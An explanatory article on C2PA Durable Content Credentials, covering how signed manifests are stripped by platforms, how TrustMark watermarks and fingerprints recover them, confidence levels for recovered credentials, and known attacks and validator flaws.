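# Durable Content Credentials: provenance that survives metadata stripping

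## What are Durable Content Credentials, and what problem do they address?

A Content Credential is a signed record stored inside an image, video or audio file. It records where the file came from and how people or software have edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body under the Linux Foundation, writes the specification for these records. C2PA formed in 2021 out of two earlier projects, the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC lead. Some cameras, editing programs and AI image generators now write Content Credentials automatically.

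The record is metadata, which is data stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, and much of the processing a file goes through online removes metadata. With Durable Content Credentials, the publisher also keeps a copy of the record in an online store. An invisible watermark in the picture and a fingerprint, a short code computed from how the picture looks, link the picture to that copy, so software can find the record even after the file has lost it.

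### What a manifest contains

C2PA calls the data structure that holds one Content Credential a manifest. A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). An assertion is a single statement, such as "made with a generative AI model" or the model of the camera. The specification lists 20 standard assertions and lets companies define their own. The two compulsory assertions are a list of actions ("created", "edited", "published") and a hard binding. The claim gathers the assertions, and the device or program that made the manifest signs the claim with a private key. A certificate of the kind that secures websites links that key to a signer.

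The hard binding ties the manifest to one file. It is a cryptographic hash, a short number that software computes from the file's bytes. Changing even one of those bytes produces a different number. The hash can skip some parts of the file, which *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) counts as a serious weakness.

A manifest can also point to source files, which C2PA calls ingredients. An ingredient may be the photograph that someone edited, a clip inside a longer video, or the prompt typed into an image generator. Ingredients can have their own manifests, so a news picture might carry one manifest from the camera, a second from the editing program that cropped it, and a third from the publisher.

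Validation software, called a validator, can confirm that nobody has altered the manifest since signing, that the signature came from the holder of a particular key, and that the manifest belongs to this file, but not that the assertions are true. If a photographer signs a caption that names the wrong city, the signature still validates. C2PA describes validation as a check on form, tampering and the signer, but not truth.

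In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "trusted" means only that a credential is intact and its signer is on C2PA's Trust List. An intact credential is "valid" even if C2PA does not recognise the signer. Version 1.0 of the specification already allowed the signer to be a camera, an app or an online service rather than a person, and allowed human signers to use a pseudonym or stay anonymous.

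### Why the record disappears

Much of the loss is a side effect of ordinary handling. When someone uploads a photograph, the platform usually resizes and compresses it and saves the result as a new file. Older software does not copy the manifest into that file. Copying it unchanged would not help much, because the new file has different bytes and the hard binding would fail. The platform would have to write a new manifest that declares the resizing and names the original as its ingredient, and many platforms have no software to do this.

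Storing the manifest outside the file, which C2PA allows, does not solve the problem by itself because the hard binding still applies in the same way. As Collomosse and Parsons point out in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (2024), re-encoding also changes the hash, so no one can use it to look up the stored copy.

Taking a screenshot also loses the original's metadata, because it creates a new file from the pixels on the screen. C2PA warns publishers against taking screenshots of credentialed files and against exporting them through tools that drop metadata. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph can do either on purpose, without any skill. The signature reveals tampering with a manifest but doesn't prevent its removal, and a file that has lost its manifest looks the same as a file that never had one.

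For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that it carried a Content Credential, and posted it to eight large platforms with default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open. A single clip cannot give a rate, but the result leaves little doubt that these platforms removed credentials by default in October 2025.

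Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test on 21 September 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, with only the videos going to YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files carried some machine-readable sign of their AI origin. A day later the platforms had put an AI label on 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%:

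| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

The researchers then downloaded as many of their own posts as they could and found that most of the original signals were gone. TikTok consistently wrote a new C2PA record of its own AI label into the file, and YouTube did something similar for some videos. So a platform may well read a credential on upload and label the post because of it, yet provide a download without the original record. Anyone who then posts that file elsewhere posts it without that record.

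In the downloaded files, the signals that survived were those that OpenAI's and Google's detection tools could read. Google's tool looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark, so a signal in the pixels survived processing that removed the metadata. This is evidence from real platforms in favor of Durable Content Credentials, but it is indirect, because SynthID marks content as AI-made and does not lead to a stored manifest, and it comes from a handful of files.

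Stripping is also only part of the reason viewers see so few labels, and making a credential durable does not help if a platform does not read it. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated items to five platforms, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105. IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, attributed part of the problem to mismatched formats. Instagram seemed to read IPTC's AI tag and ignore C2PA manifests, LinkedIn did the reverse, and Pinterest could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's.

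### Metadata, watermark and fingerprint

Durable Content Credentials combine signed metadata with two soft bindings, a watermark and a fingerprint, which fail in different ways. A soft binding is a link between the manifest and the content that still holds after the file's bytes have changed.

Of the three, only signed metadata holds the full record, and a validator can check it offline. Its weakness is that platforms can strip it from the file, as the platform tests showed.

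A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound that a detector can read but people do not notice. It can survive resizing, a screenshot, or even a photograph of a screen, but it cannot hold much data. Collomosse and Parsons say the capacity is usually a few hundred bits, because a stronger signal would become noticeable. In TrustMark, a watermark that Adobe has released as open-source software, they report that 28 of every 100 bits go to correcting errors, which leaves 72 for an identifier. Those 72 bits could hold only nine characters of plain text, which is far too little for a manifest but enough for a number that points to one.

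Watermarks are also open to attack. Researchers have removed them by using software to reconstruct the image, and an attacker can copy a watermark from one picture into another. Secrecy would normally be the defence, but these watermarks are meant for everyone to read. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study, likewise lists forgery as a weakness of watermarks, though it recommends them for recovering lost metadata.

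Software computes a fingerprint from the picture or sound itself and compares it with stored fingerprints, much as a music-recognition app identifies a song from a short sample. Because the fingerprint adds nothing to the content, an attacker has nothing to strip out. But matching is approximate and can confuse two similar pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person review any credential found this way. A fingerprint also doesn't show whether a stored record exists, so a browser relying on fingerprints alone would have to query a database about every picture without metadata. Collomosse and Parsons object to this on grounds of scale and privacy.

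Each part makes up for what the others lack. The watermark shows that a record exists and where to find it, the stored manifest contains the signed details, and a fingerprint in that manifest helps expose a watermark copied from another picture.

Definitions of durable Content Credentials differ slightly. Under C2PA's looser definition, a Content Credential is durable if a copy is stored in an online manifest repository and at least one soft binding leads to it, so a watermark or a fingerprint alone would qualify. The Content Authenticity Initiative and the security agencies that later took up the idea mean both together, so a buyer who sees the word "durable" on a product should ask which soft bindings it uses.

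### From soft bindings to a named method

The components of Durable Content Credentials are older than the name. The glossary of version 1.0 of the specification, from 2022, already defined soft bindings, fingerprints, watermarks and manifest repositories. It also gave the example of a file separated from its manifest, where a fingerprint search could find a copy with the manifest intact. But it did not recommend routinely using all of these together.

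That came in 2024 in the Content Authenticity Initiative's blog post *Durable Content Credentials*. Critics had been arguing that neither signed metadata nor invisible watermarks would be enough to stop misinformation. The post agreed, presented the combination of metadata, watermark and fingerprint as the answer, and noted that the specification had always allowed for soft bindings. It also said the method is a poor fit for a photojournalist with privacy concerns, who may not want any record of a picture on a server and would do better to protect the file on its way from camera to publisher.

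Collomosse and Parsons wrote in the May/June 2024 issue of *IEEE Computer Graphics and Applications* that all social media sites were then routinely stripping C2PA metadata. They described a working system that used TrustMark for the watermark, a neural network for the fingerprint, and a browser extension to show the recovered credential. Adobe was already fingerprinting many millions of images a day from Firefly, its image generator. Both authors worked for Adobe, and the performance figures are for Adobe's own tools.

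The paper acknowledges that a determined attacker can strip the watermark. Its case for durability is much stronger against careless platforms than against people who want to remove the record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's announcement of the paper, *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, claimed more, calling the method "the solution to the metadata stripping problem" and promising permanent provenance wherever an image goes.

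### What the security agencies recommend

In January 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre backed Durable Content Credentials. Their joint guidance, the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), defines these as Content Credentials plus a digital watermark and a robust system for matching fingerprints.

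Most of the agencies' advice is about preparation. They want organisations to start by keeping metadata unaltered at every internal step, from receiving a file to storing and publishing it, and to require the same of suppliers and subcontractors. They admit that this alone may be a significant challenge for some. They also advise joining the standards community and deciding whether to attach credentials at capture, during editing or just before publication.

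Organisations should then store their media securely, preferably read-only, in a database that lets them find the original when a copy without its metadata turns up elsewhere. This goes further than C2PA's method, which requires storing the manifest but not the picture. The last step is to add the watermark and a reference to a fingerprint.

The agencies exclude the technical details of secure implementation, so an organisation has to look elsewhere for guidance on choosing a watermark or deciding how close a fingerprint match must be to be relied on. Their evidence that the durable form works is also limited. They mention experiments in recovering credentials from printed copies of images, citing a session at an Adobe conference.

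The agencies do not present provenance as sufficient. Credentials can help establish who made something and when, where and how they made it, but not why. Detection tools remain necessary because some people will never disclose that they used AI, although the agencies expect a permanent contest between detection and evasion. They therefore call for transparency laws and for public education, which includes the caution that a missing credential should not by itself count against a file.

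Two of the four agencies, the CCCS and the NCSC, returned to the subject in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025). The Canadian government's open-data record dates it to 4 December 2025. The agencies cover more technologies here and are more reserved than in the earlier guidance. They discuss C2PA alongside trusted timestamps, digital ledgers and web archives, and endorse no product or method. They describe public provenance technology as immature and suggest trials or partial adoption, perhaps for critical content only.

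Its most useful addition is a set of questions to ask before buying anything, on matters such as cost, privacy and ease of checking. Two of them, who vouches for the record and how long it must last, bear directly on durable credentials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its British partner doubt that organisations will gain much trust by signing their own provenance records, and they suggest using outside operators or auditors. Proving that a recording is genuine after more than 25 years could be hard, because certificate providers and hosting companies close. Manifest repositories can close too, and a watermark is of little use once the repository it points to has shut down.

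The two agencies are also sceptical of watermarks. They do not classify them as a provenance mechanism, though they see some value in them as one layer of defence. The hidden watermark they describe distorts when someone edits the picture, which reveals the edit. Durable Content Credentials need a watermark that stays readable after such edits, so only part of the criticism applies to them.

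## How is a removed credential found again?

In one of C2PA's examples of recovery, a graphic designer illustrating a novel uses an AI image generator to show floodwater destroying a famous monument. The generator attaches a manifest that records the use of AI, because the law in the designer's country requires one, and the designer adds an invisible watermark. Someone else then takes a screenshot and posts it on several social media sites as news.

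The screenshot has no manifest, but the watermark is still in the pixels. A viewer's browser detects it and puts a small Content Credentials icon on the picture. When the viewer clicks the icon, the browser fetches the stored manifest and shows that the picture came from an AI tool.

The story is invented, and it assumes a browser that checks for watermarks, which few people have. The steps are real, though, and Adobe runs a service that performs them.

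### Creating the credential

The watermark has to go in before signing, because adding it afterward would break the hard binding. A news agency that receives a signed picture can still watermark it, but must then sign another manifest.

As the Content Authenticity Initiative describes it, software embeds in the picture of the monument a short identifier and an indication of where the manifest will be stored. It then computes a fingerprint of the picture. It puts the identifier and the fingerprint in the manifest, next to the statement that AI made the picture, and signs everything together. Finally, it writes the manifest into the file and sends a copy to a manifest repository. Because the signature covers the fingerprint, later replacing that fingerprint with another picture's would invalidate the manifest.

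### Recovering it from the screenshot

Recovery runs roughly in reverse:

1. Software on the viewer's device looks for a watermark in the screenshot and reads the identifier.
2. It sends the identifier to a manifest repository, which looks for a match.
3. It downloads the matching manifest.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the screenshot and compares it with the one in the manifest.
5. It checks the manifest's signature and displays the credential.

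The fingerprint comparison replaces the hard binding, which cannot match a screenshot. It detects both misread identifiers and copied watermarks. C2PA treats the comparison as optional in its implementation guidance and also allows software to show the result to a person, who compares the pictures.

A failed comparison can mean either that the manifest belongs to a different picture or that someone has edited this one. If the person who posted the screenshot had painted a fleeing crowd into the water, the fingerprints might no longer match, and the software could withhold a credential that the viewer would want to see.

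Recovering a credential this way probably takes longer than the few milliseconds that the Content Authenticity Initiative gives. A good graphics card could plausibly read the watermark that quickly, but the lookup also needs requests over the internet.

### How TrustMark hides an identifier

TrustMark, Adobe's open-source watermark, uses one neural network, the embedder, to add the identifier to a picture and another, the extractor, to read it back. Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023) explain in *TrustMark* that the embedder works on a copy of the picture shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. The software subtracts this copy from its watermarked version, which leaves a faint pattern. It then stretches the pattern to the size of the original and adds it there, so large pictures keep their fine detail.

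The researchers trained the two networks together and damaged every picture between embedding and extraction. Each picture went through a possible flip, a crop and a resize, plus two other kinds of damage drawn from a list of 15 that included JPEG compression, blur, noise and colour shifts. The extractor then tried to read the bits. The researchers used its errors to train both networks, so the embedder learned to make patterns that survive this damage.

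Training minimises a total error made up of two parts:

L_total = α × L_quality + L_recovery

L_quality measures how much the watermark changes the picture, L_recovery measures how badly the extractor reads the bits, and α sets the balance between the two. The researchers started with α at 0.05 so that the extractor would first learn to read the watermark, then raised it to make the watermark fainter. A final value of 20 gives TrustMark-B, and 27.5 gives TrustMark-Q, which favours image quality.

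Making a watermark more robust lowers image quality. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a fainter watermark. TrustMark-B reached 53 dB when trained without simulated damage, and 40 dB when trained with the most severe damage. Collomosse and Parsons give 40 dB as about the lowest that creative professionals usually accept. *TrustMark* (Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports quality above 43 dB.

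A longer identifier also has drawbacks. When Bui and colleagues increased the watermark from 32 bits to 200, quality fell by 7.5 dB and the extractor's accuracy by 11%.

On three sets of test pictures, TrustMark-Q read nearly every bit correctly from undamaged files and 95 to 96% of bits from damaged ones. Random guessing would get 50% right. Two older methods, RivaGAN and StegaStamp, read 70 to 82% correctly from the damaged files. A third, RoSteALS, read 93 to 94% correctly but changed the pictures far more than TrustMark-Q did.

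These tests used the same kinds of simulated damage as the training, which helps TrustMark, although the researchers retrained the competing methods on that damage wherever it improved their results. Simulated damage also only approximates what platforms do to images. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ* says the watermark survives screenshots, cropping of up to about 20% of the picture's area and, at one and a half times the normal strength, printing on paper or a tote bag. The FAQ gives no success rates for screenshots or prints.

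### How often the whole identifier comes back

A single wrong bit produces a different identifier, so 96% accuracy would not be enough without error correction. TrustMark uses a BCH code, a standard technique that adds check bits calculated from the identifier. If a few bits change, the software can use the check bits to find and correct them.

This code uses seven check bits for each error it can correct, roughly because it takes seven bits to specify a position in TrustMark's 100-bit string. The published format has 28 check bits, so it can correct four errors. The remaining 72 bits allow 2^72 different identifiers, or about 4.7 billion trillion.

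Four errors in 100 bits is 96% accuracy, and it is tempting to conclude that a watermark with 96% accuracy nearly always works. But 96% is an average, and many pictures will have more than four errors. If every bit had a separate 4% chance of being wrong, the share of pictures with four errors or fewer would be:

Σ C(100, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(100−k), for k from 0 to 4 ≈ 0.63

So the software would recover the identifier from about 63% of damaged pictures and fail on the other 37%.

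This is a simplification, because errors are not independent. A badly blurred picture will lose many bits, while one that has only been resized may lose none. Published results show this clustering. On one test set, TrustMark-Q had an average bit accuracy of 96% with a spread between pictures of 10 percentage points, but independent errors would give a spread of only about 2. Suppose nine pictures in ten came through perfectly and the tenth lost 40 of its 100 bits. The average would still be 96%, but the software would recover 90% of the identifiers. The true recovery rate for that kind of damage is therefore probably above 63%, but bit accuracy alone cannot show by how much. Bui and colleagues applied no error correction in their 2023 results, so those results do not include a rate for whole identifiers.

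In the current format, as implemented in Adobe's *trustmark 0.2.2*, four of the 100 bits record which of four error-correction levels the watermark uses. The user chooses the level. The one that corrects four errors now leaves 68 bits for the identifier instead of the published 72.

| Errors corrected | Check bits | Identifier bits | Identifiers recovered at 96% accuracy, if errors were independent | Random identifiers issued before a repeat is as likely as not |
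|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 75 | 46% | 230 billion |
| 4 | 28 | 68 | 66% | 20 billion |
| 5 | 35 | 61 | 81% | 1.8 billion |
| 8 | 56 | 40 | 99% | 1.2 million |

The last two columns are calculated, not measured. They count errors in 96 bits and leave out the four that record the level, because the software tries the other levels if it misreads those four. This is why the second row has 66% instead of 63%. TrustMark identifiers are random numbers, so they can repeat. The most robust setting would suit a small archive, but a busy image generator using it could run into repeats within days.

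Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* specifies that its lookup service uses the setting that corrects four errors, along with TrustMark-P, a fainter version of the watermark than the two in the 2023 paper. The Content Authenticity Initiative says that TrustMark-P is less robust to severe damage but survives most platforms. The published accuracy of TrustMark-Q is therefore only a rough guide to the accuracy of Adobe's service.

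### Searching by fingerprint

If the screenshot's watermark is unreadable, or the designer never added one, software can search by fingerprint instead. In Adobe's system, which Collomosse and Parsons describe, a neural network turns each picture into a grid of 12,544 numbers, which the software compresses into a short code.

The network was trained on pairs of versions of the same picture. Training pushed their codes closer together if the versions differed only by resizing, compression or similar handling, and further apart if someone had edited the content, so that an altered picture would not be matched to the original's credential.

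The search has two stages. The software first finds the stored codes nearest to the screenshot's code, which is fast even in a large database but also brings up pictures that merely look similar. A second network then scores the screenshot against each picture on this shortlist, and the system rejects pairs that score below a threshold. Collomosse and Parsons found the second stage essential for keeping out false matches at scale.

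A match is still a judgement of similarity, and a larger database makes mistakes more likely. If the system wrongly matched only one pair of pictures in a billion, a search among a billion records would still produce about one false match on average. Two photographers standing side by side at a flood could take almost identical pictures with quite different manifests. A stricter threshold would separate them but also reject more real matches.

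Each search also requires a fair amount of server computation, so it is better for a browser to look for a watermark first and contact a repository only if it finds one. This avoids searches for manifests that do not exist. The browser can check for the watermark on the viewer's device, using an extractor of about 35 megabytes.

### Knowing which repository to ask

Anyone can run a manifest repository, and C2PA thinks it unlikely that a single one will hold every manifest. It expects groups of repositories to form by industry, such as one shared by news broadcasters. C2PA has specified a common interface, the C2PA Soft Binding Resolution API, so that the same software can use them all.

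A program sends the identifier and the name of the watermarking method, and the repository returns a list of matching manifests. Approximate matches include a score from 0 to 100. The program can also upload the picture, or send a link to it if the file is large. An earlier C2PA version of the interface only supported searching for and fetching manifests. The current one also has commands for storing a manifest, linking it to a watermark, pointing that watermark to a newer manifest and deleting the manifest. A repository can also issue a receipt as proof that it took in a manifest.

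The method's name must come from C2PA's list of approved watermarks and fingerprints. Developers apply to have a method added. C2PA's technical working group decides whether to add it and can later remove it if it proves malicious. In the flood example, the browser shows its icon only after finding the watermark's method on the list.

The browser still has to find the repository that has the manifest for the flood picture. It could query every known repository, but that becomes slow as their number grows and reveals the viewer's interest to all of them. C2PA's alternative is a shared directory on a distributed ledger, which is a database, such as a blockchain, that many independent parties maintain jointly. The browser looks up the identifier there and gets the address of the right repository. But publishers don't have to register their manifests in the directory, so it will have gaps.

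Companies use different watermarks, some of them proprietary, and a browser cannot run every company's detector on every picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a workaround that Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have demonstrated. The picture has a second watermark that identifies which company's watermark is also present. The browser reads this second watermark with open-source code, then loads the right detector.

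The signpost is a TrustMark watermark. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using TrustMark with C2PA*, it should contain the other watermark's number from C2PA's list and use the setting that corrects eight errors. That setting allows only a small number of identifiers, but there are enough because the list is short.

Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks* that, contrary to intuition, various open-source watermarks can coexist in one image. The Content Authenticity Initiative puts the loss of image quality at 2 to 3 dB. TrustMark cannot share an image with a second TrustMark, which overwrites the first, or with watermarks derived from its code.

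### The privacy cost

The stored copy of a manifest may include things its creator would rather not publish. C2PA therefore recommends making storage opt-in and letting creators edit or delete what they have stored, or choose which manifests the public can search.

Recovery is harder when a picture has more than one manifest. Suppose a photographer signs a picture with its location, stores the manifest, and later publishes a version without the location. The picture looks the same, so a watermark or fingerprint can still lead to the first manifest, which includes the location. C2PA warns creators about this risk. Deleting the first manifest would solve the problem, but a ledger is designed to prevent deletion, so an entry pointing to the manifest could remain after the manifest is gone.

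Each lookup also reveals to a repository which picture a viewer is looking at. C2PA recommends asking viewers before making a query and computing the watermark or fingerprint on their own device, so that the picture never leaves it. The workflow in Adobe's documentation does not follow the second recommendation. The program reads the watermark locally, but then uploads the whole picture with the watermark as a hint, so that Adobe's server can compare fingerprints. Giving Adobe the picture hardly matters if it is a screenshot already on social media, but it would matter for a private photograph.

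### Who can look up a credential in 2026

Adobe has the most complete publicly documented system. Its free Content Authenticity app attaches durable credentials, its cloud repository stores the manifests, and its browser extension and Inspect website display them. Developers can build their own tools with the lookup service and TrustMark's free code. The lookup service searches Adobe's repository, so it will not find a manifest that a publisher has stored only in another repository.

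Digimarc offers businesses a similar service called Validate, with its own watermark and an open-source Chrome extension. In the joint demonstration, a single extension could read both companies' watermarks and fetch credentials from either one.

People have to install or visit each of these tools. LinkedIn and TikTok display Content Credentials themselves, but displaying a manifest that is still in the file is different from searching for one that has been removed. A viewer who came across the flood picture in an ordinary browser would see no icon, even if the watermark were intact and the manifest were still stored. TrustMark works only on still images, so the publisher would need a different watermark for a video of the flood.

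## What does a recovered credential prove?

Suppose the viewer has the right software, and it finds the manifest for the screenshot of the flooded monument. The viewer might then conclude that the manifest belongs to a picture like this one, that nobody has changed this file since it was signed, and that the manifest's statements are true. Recovery gives good evidence for only the first conclusion. The second is wrong because the screenshot is a different file from the one that was signed, and no check on a file can show that the manifest's statements are true.

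### What each check supports

| Check | Does the manifest belong to content like this? | Is the file unchanged since signing? | Are the statements true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A watermark leads to the manifest | Probably, unless someone copied the watermark | No evidence | No evidence |
| The stored fingerprint matches | Probably, but matching is approximate | No evidence | No evidence |
| The stored hash matches the file | Yes | Yes, apart from any parts the hash skips | No evidence |
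| The signature is intact | No evidence by itself | No evidence by itself | Shows only whose key signed them |

The other checks still depend on the signature, because it protects the stored fingerprint and hash.

C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding, and it grades the manifest separately from the file. The flood picture's manifest can be "trusted" even though the screenshot isn't a "valid" asset, so a tool that shows one tick for both would mislead people.

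Whether the statements are true depends on who signed them and what the signer could know. An online service that generates a picture and signs its manifest is well placed to know that AI made the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft study, treats statements as accurate if Microsoft both generated the picture and signed the manifest online. The owner of an ordinary PC controls every program on it, including the one that writes manifests, and could make that program sign something false. C2PA's certification programme now assigns security levels to signing certificates, but there is no guidance yet on how to show these levels to viewers.

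The signer may not vouch for everything in the manifest. C2PA lists "gathered" assertions, such as text a person typed in, separately and does not attribute them to the signer.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

The Microsoft researchers worked out how much confidence each combination of results from the manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks deserves. They assumed that a secure cloud service creates and signs the picture, watermarks it, and stores the manifest and a fingerprint. They listed 60 combinations, allowing for attacks and for errors such as a repository that does not respond. Only 20 give high confidence, and all of these require a manifest whose hash matches the file. That manifest is either still in the file or found in a repository through a watermark.

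| Confidence | Combinations | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | The file has a manifest, and its hash matches |
| High | 4 | A watermark leads to a stored manifest, and its hash matches |
| Low | 10 | A watermark leads to a stored manifest, but its hash does not match |
| Lowest | 18 | A fingerprint matches, but no watermark leads to a manifest |
| None | 12 | Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint leads to a manifest |

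The numbers are counts of result types, not files, so they do not mean that a third of online pictures would pass. Microsoft expects most files to end up with no confirmed provenance until C2PA is more common.

The flood picture can fall into either of the two groups where a watermark leads to a manifest. In the screenshot, the watermark is readable and the fingerprint matches, but the stored hash does not. Microsoft classes this as "media modified", with low confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. For instance, someone could have altered the name on a street sign to make the flood appear to be in another city.

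Suppose someone deletes only the manifest from the original file and emails the result to a friend. The friend sees the same picture as the person looking at the screenshot, and the watermark leads to the same stored manifest, but this time the hash matches because it never covered the manifest. Microsoft classes this as a "match", with high confidence.

High-confidence recovery is therefore rare. The hash matches only if stripping removes the manifest and almost nothing else. Platforms normally re-encode uploads, so their copies get low confidence even if nobody has tampered with them. A tool that leaves the pixels alone can also break the match if it strips all metadata, because C2PA recommends that the hash cover other metadata where possible, such as the camera's record of date and place.

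### Whether to show a near match

The Content Authenticity Initiative has a less strict standard. Under its procedure, software can display a recovered credential if the fingerprint matches and the signature is intact, so the screenshot would qualify. Microsoft recommends that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, in which case the same viewer would see no result.

Microsoft's caution is reasonable because only the hash reliably detects small edits. An attacker can also adjust the pixels of one picture until its fingerprint matches another's. If software then displays the other picture's credential, it puts the signer's name on a picture the signer never saw. Microsoft expects the problem to shrink as more platforms keep manifests, or write new ones after re-encoding, because more copies will then have their own matching manifest.

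Durable Content Credentials exist mainly for screenshots and platform copies, so if software hides every recovered credential without a matching hash, recovery is of little use to ordinary viewers. How far a near match can be trusted also depends on what the credential states. An AI-generated picture is still AI-generated after someone crops or recolours it, so a near match is decent evidence for an AI label. It is poor evidence that a photograph is unedited, because even a tiny edit makes that claim false.

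A sensible compromise would be to show the AI label on the screenshot, with a warning that this copy differs from the signed one, and to be much stricter about claims that a photograph is genuine. Microsoft's advice is compatible with this, since it allows lower-confidence results if the display clearly distinguishes them. Someone could still forge a watermark to make a real photograph look AI-generated.

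A fingerprint match without a watermark is weaker still, and Microsoft would reserve such matches mainly for forensic investigators. After an attacker has removed both the manifest and the watermark, a fingerprint match may be the only lead left. An investigator can compare each candidate with the picture and weigh it against other evidence, which most people scrolling through a feed will not do. The study notes that a manual check could raise confidence above the level in its list. Checking by eye requires the repository to keep at least a thumbnail of each picture, which adds to storage costs.

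### When someone swaps the manifest or the watermark

A false manifest is harder to deal with than a missing one. In one of C2PA's examples, an impostor takes a photojournalist's picture and replaces its manifest with one he signed himself, but leaves the photojournalist's watermark in place. To expose him, the viewer's software has to read the watermark even though the file already has a manifest, then fetch the stored manifest and show both manifests.

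When two manifests name different signers or give different histories, the viewer must notice the conflict and decide which to believe. C2PA suggests that the viewer might prefer the one from a trusted repository. An honest editor also signs a new manifest, so a difference between the two doesn't prove fraud. But that new manifest should list the earlier version as an ingredient, which an impostor has good reason to leave out.

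Microsoft's list includes a simple version of this attack, in which the impostor's manifest has the wrong hash for the file. The watermark then leads to the original manifest, whose hash matches, and the original is rated high confidence. If a more careful impostor computed the right hash, Microsoft's procedure would never read the watermark, because it stops as soon as it finds a valid manifest with a matching hash. Its protection against this impostor is the list of trusted signers, which fails if he uses a stolen key or an approved app. The study suggests comparing a file's manifest with those in outside repositories, but only as a topic for further research.

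In another C2PA example, an attacker removes the manifest from a journalist's audio recording, makes the watermark unreadable, and embeds a new watermark that leads to a false manifest in a watermarking company's repository. Every check can then succeed. The false manifest's signature is intact, and the fingerprint matches if the attacker computed it from this recording. If nobody has re-encoded the file since, the hash also matches, and the false manifest would meet Microsoft's standard for a high-confidence match, provided the signer is on the trust list.

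C2PA's imagined listener isn't fooled, because they notice that the attacker, not the journalist, signed the manifest. This check works only if the listener already knows whose recording it is. The signer's name may not help much either, because C2PA's own trust list has covered hardware and software rather than people since version 2.0 of the specification. The real manifest and the false one could therefore both name the same recording app. A fingerprint search might find the journalist's manifest if it is still in a repository, but the listener would have to think to search for it.

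### Valid manifests that leave out AI

An attacker can also mislead people by omission. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the name "Integrity Clash" to an image whose valid manifest presents it as human work while its watermark marks it as AI-generated. Each check succeeds on its own, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the results.

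The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, and watermarked them with Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They signed one set of copies with an honest manifest that disclosed the use of AI, and another with a misleading manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo editor. When they submitted both versions of one image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website, the result depended entirely on the manifest. The site reported an AI-generated image for the honest manifest and a human-edited image for the misleading one. Its only warning for either version was that the certificate's issuer was not recognised.

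Their solution is to read both the manifest and the watermark and flag any picture that has a valid manifest without an AI disclosure but also has an AI watermark. They counted the watermark as present if the detector read more than 75% of its 256 bits correctly. The test set of 3,500 images consisted of seven versions of the original 500:

- one with neither a watermark nor a manifest
- one with only the watermark
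- one with the watermark and the honest manifest
- four with the watermark and the misleading manifest, of which three had first gone through JPEG compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

The joint check classified all 3,500 correctly, including the 2,000 with a misleading manifest.

The perfect score mostly reflects how robust Pixel Seal is. The detector matched about 50% of bits in images with no watermark, as expected by chance, and at least 90% in every watermarked image. With a weaker watermark, some damaged images would fall below the threshold, leaving only the misleading manifest. Nemecek and colleagues tested no other watermark. They signed everything with certificates they had made themselves, so they did not show that a trusted editing program would sign such a manifest. They also included no camera photographs, so they could not measure how often the check would wrongly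 flag a photographer's work.

The researchers say the specification permits the omission, which is only partly right. Since version 2.1, a standard manifest must include an action recording that someone created or opened the file, and their misleading manifest records only an edit. But the Verify website did not flag the missing action, and adding an "opened" action would probably satisfy the rule without any mention of AI.

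The experiment is a good argument for reading a Durable Content Credential's watermark even when the file has a valid manifest. Pixel Seal could reveal only that the picture was AI-generated, but a durable watermark can lead to the earlier manifest, so the viewer can see what the later one leaves out. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a research review, calls a disagreement between a watermark and a signed history a concrete reason to investigate. The disagreement doesn't prove that the signed history is false, because the watermark could be the forgery.

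### Flaws a recovered manifest inherits

This section has so far assumed that the signature check works. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Enis Golaszewski and colleagues analysed version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several validators and the certification programme, and concluded that C2PA achieves none of the five security goals they considered. That is a little harsh, since the researchers added three of those goals themselves. They found no fault with the underlying cryptography, only with how C2PA uses it.

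The most serious flaw is that validators can miss revoked certificates. If someone steals or misuses a signing key, the issuer can revoke its certificate, but C2PA makes checking for revocation optional for privacy reasons. A manifest fails on this point only if a check reports a revocation, so a validator that skips the check won't detect the problem.

This has already happened with a Nikon Z6 III, which Adam Horshack used to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect website still showed the signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified validator, showed it as invalid. Neither showed the revocation. Fetching the manifest from a repository would not change these results, because the same validators would check it in the same way.

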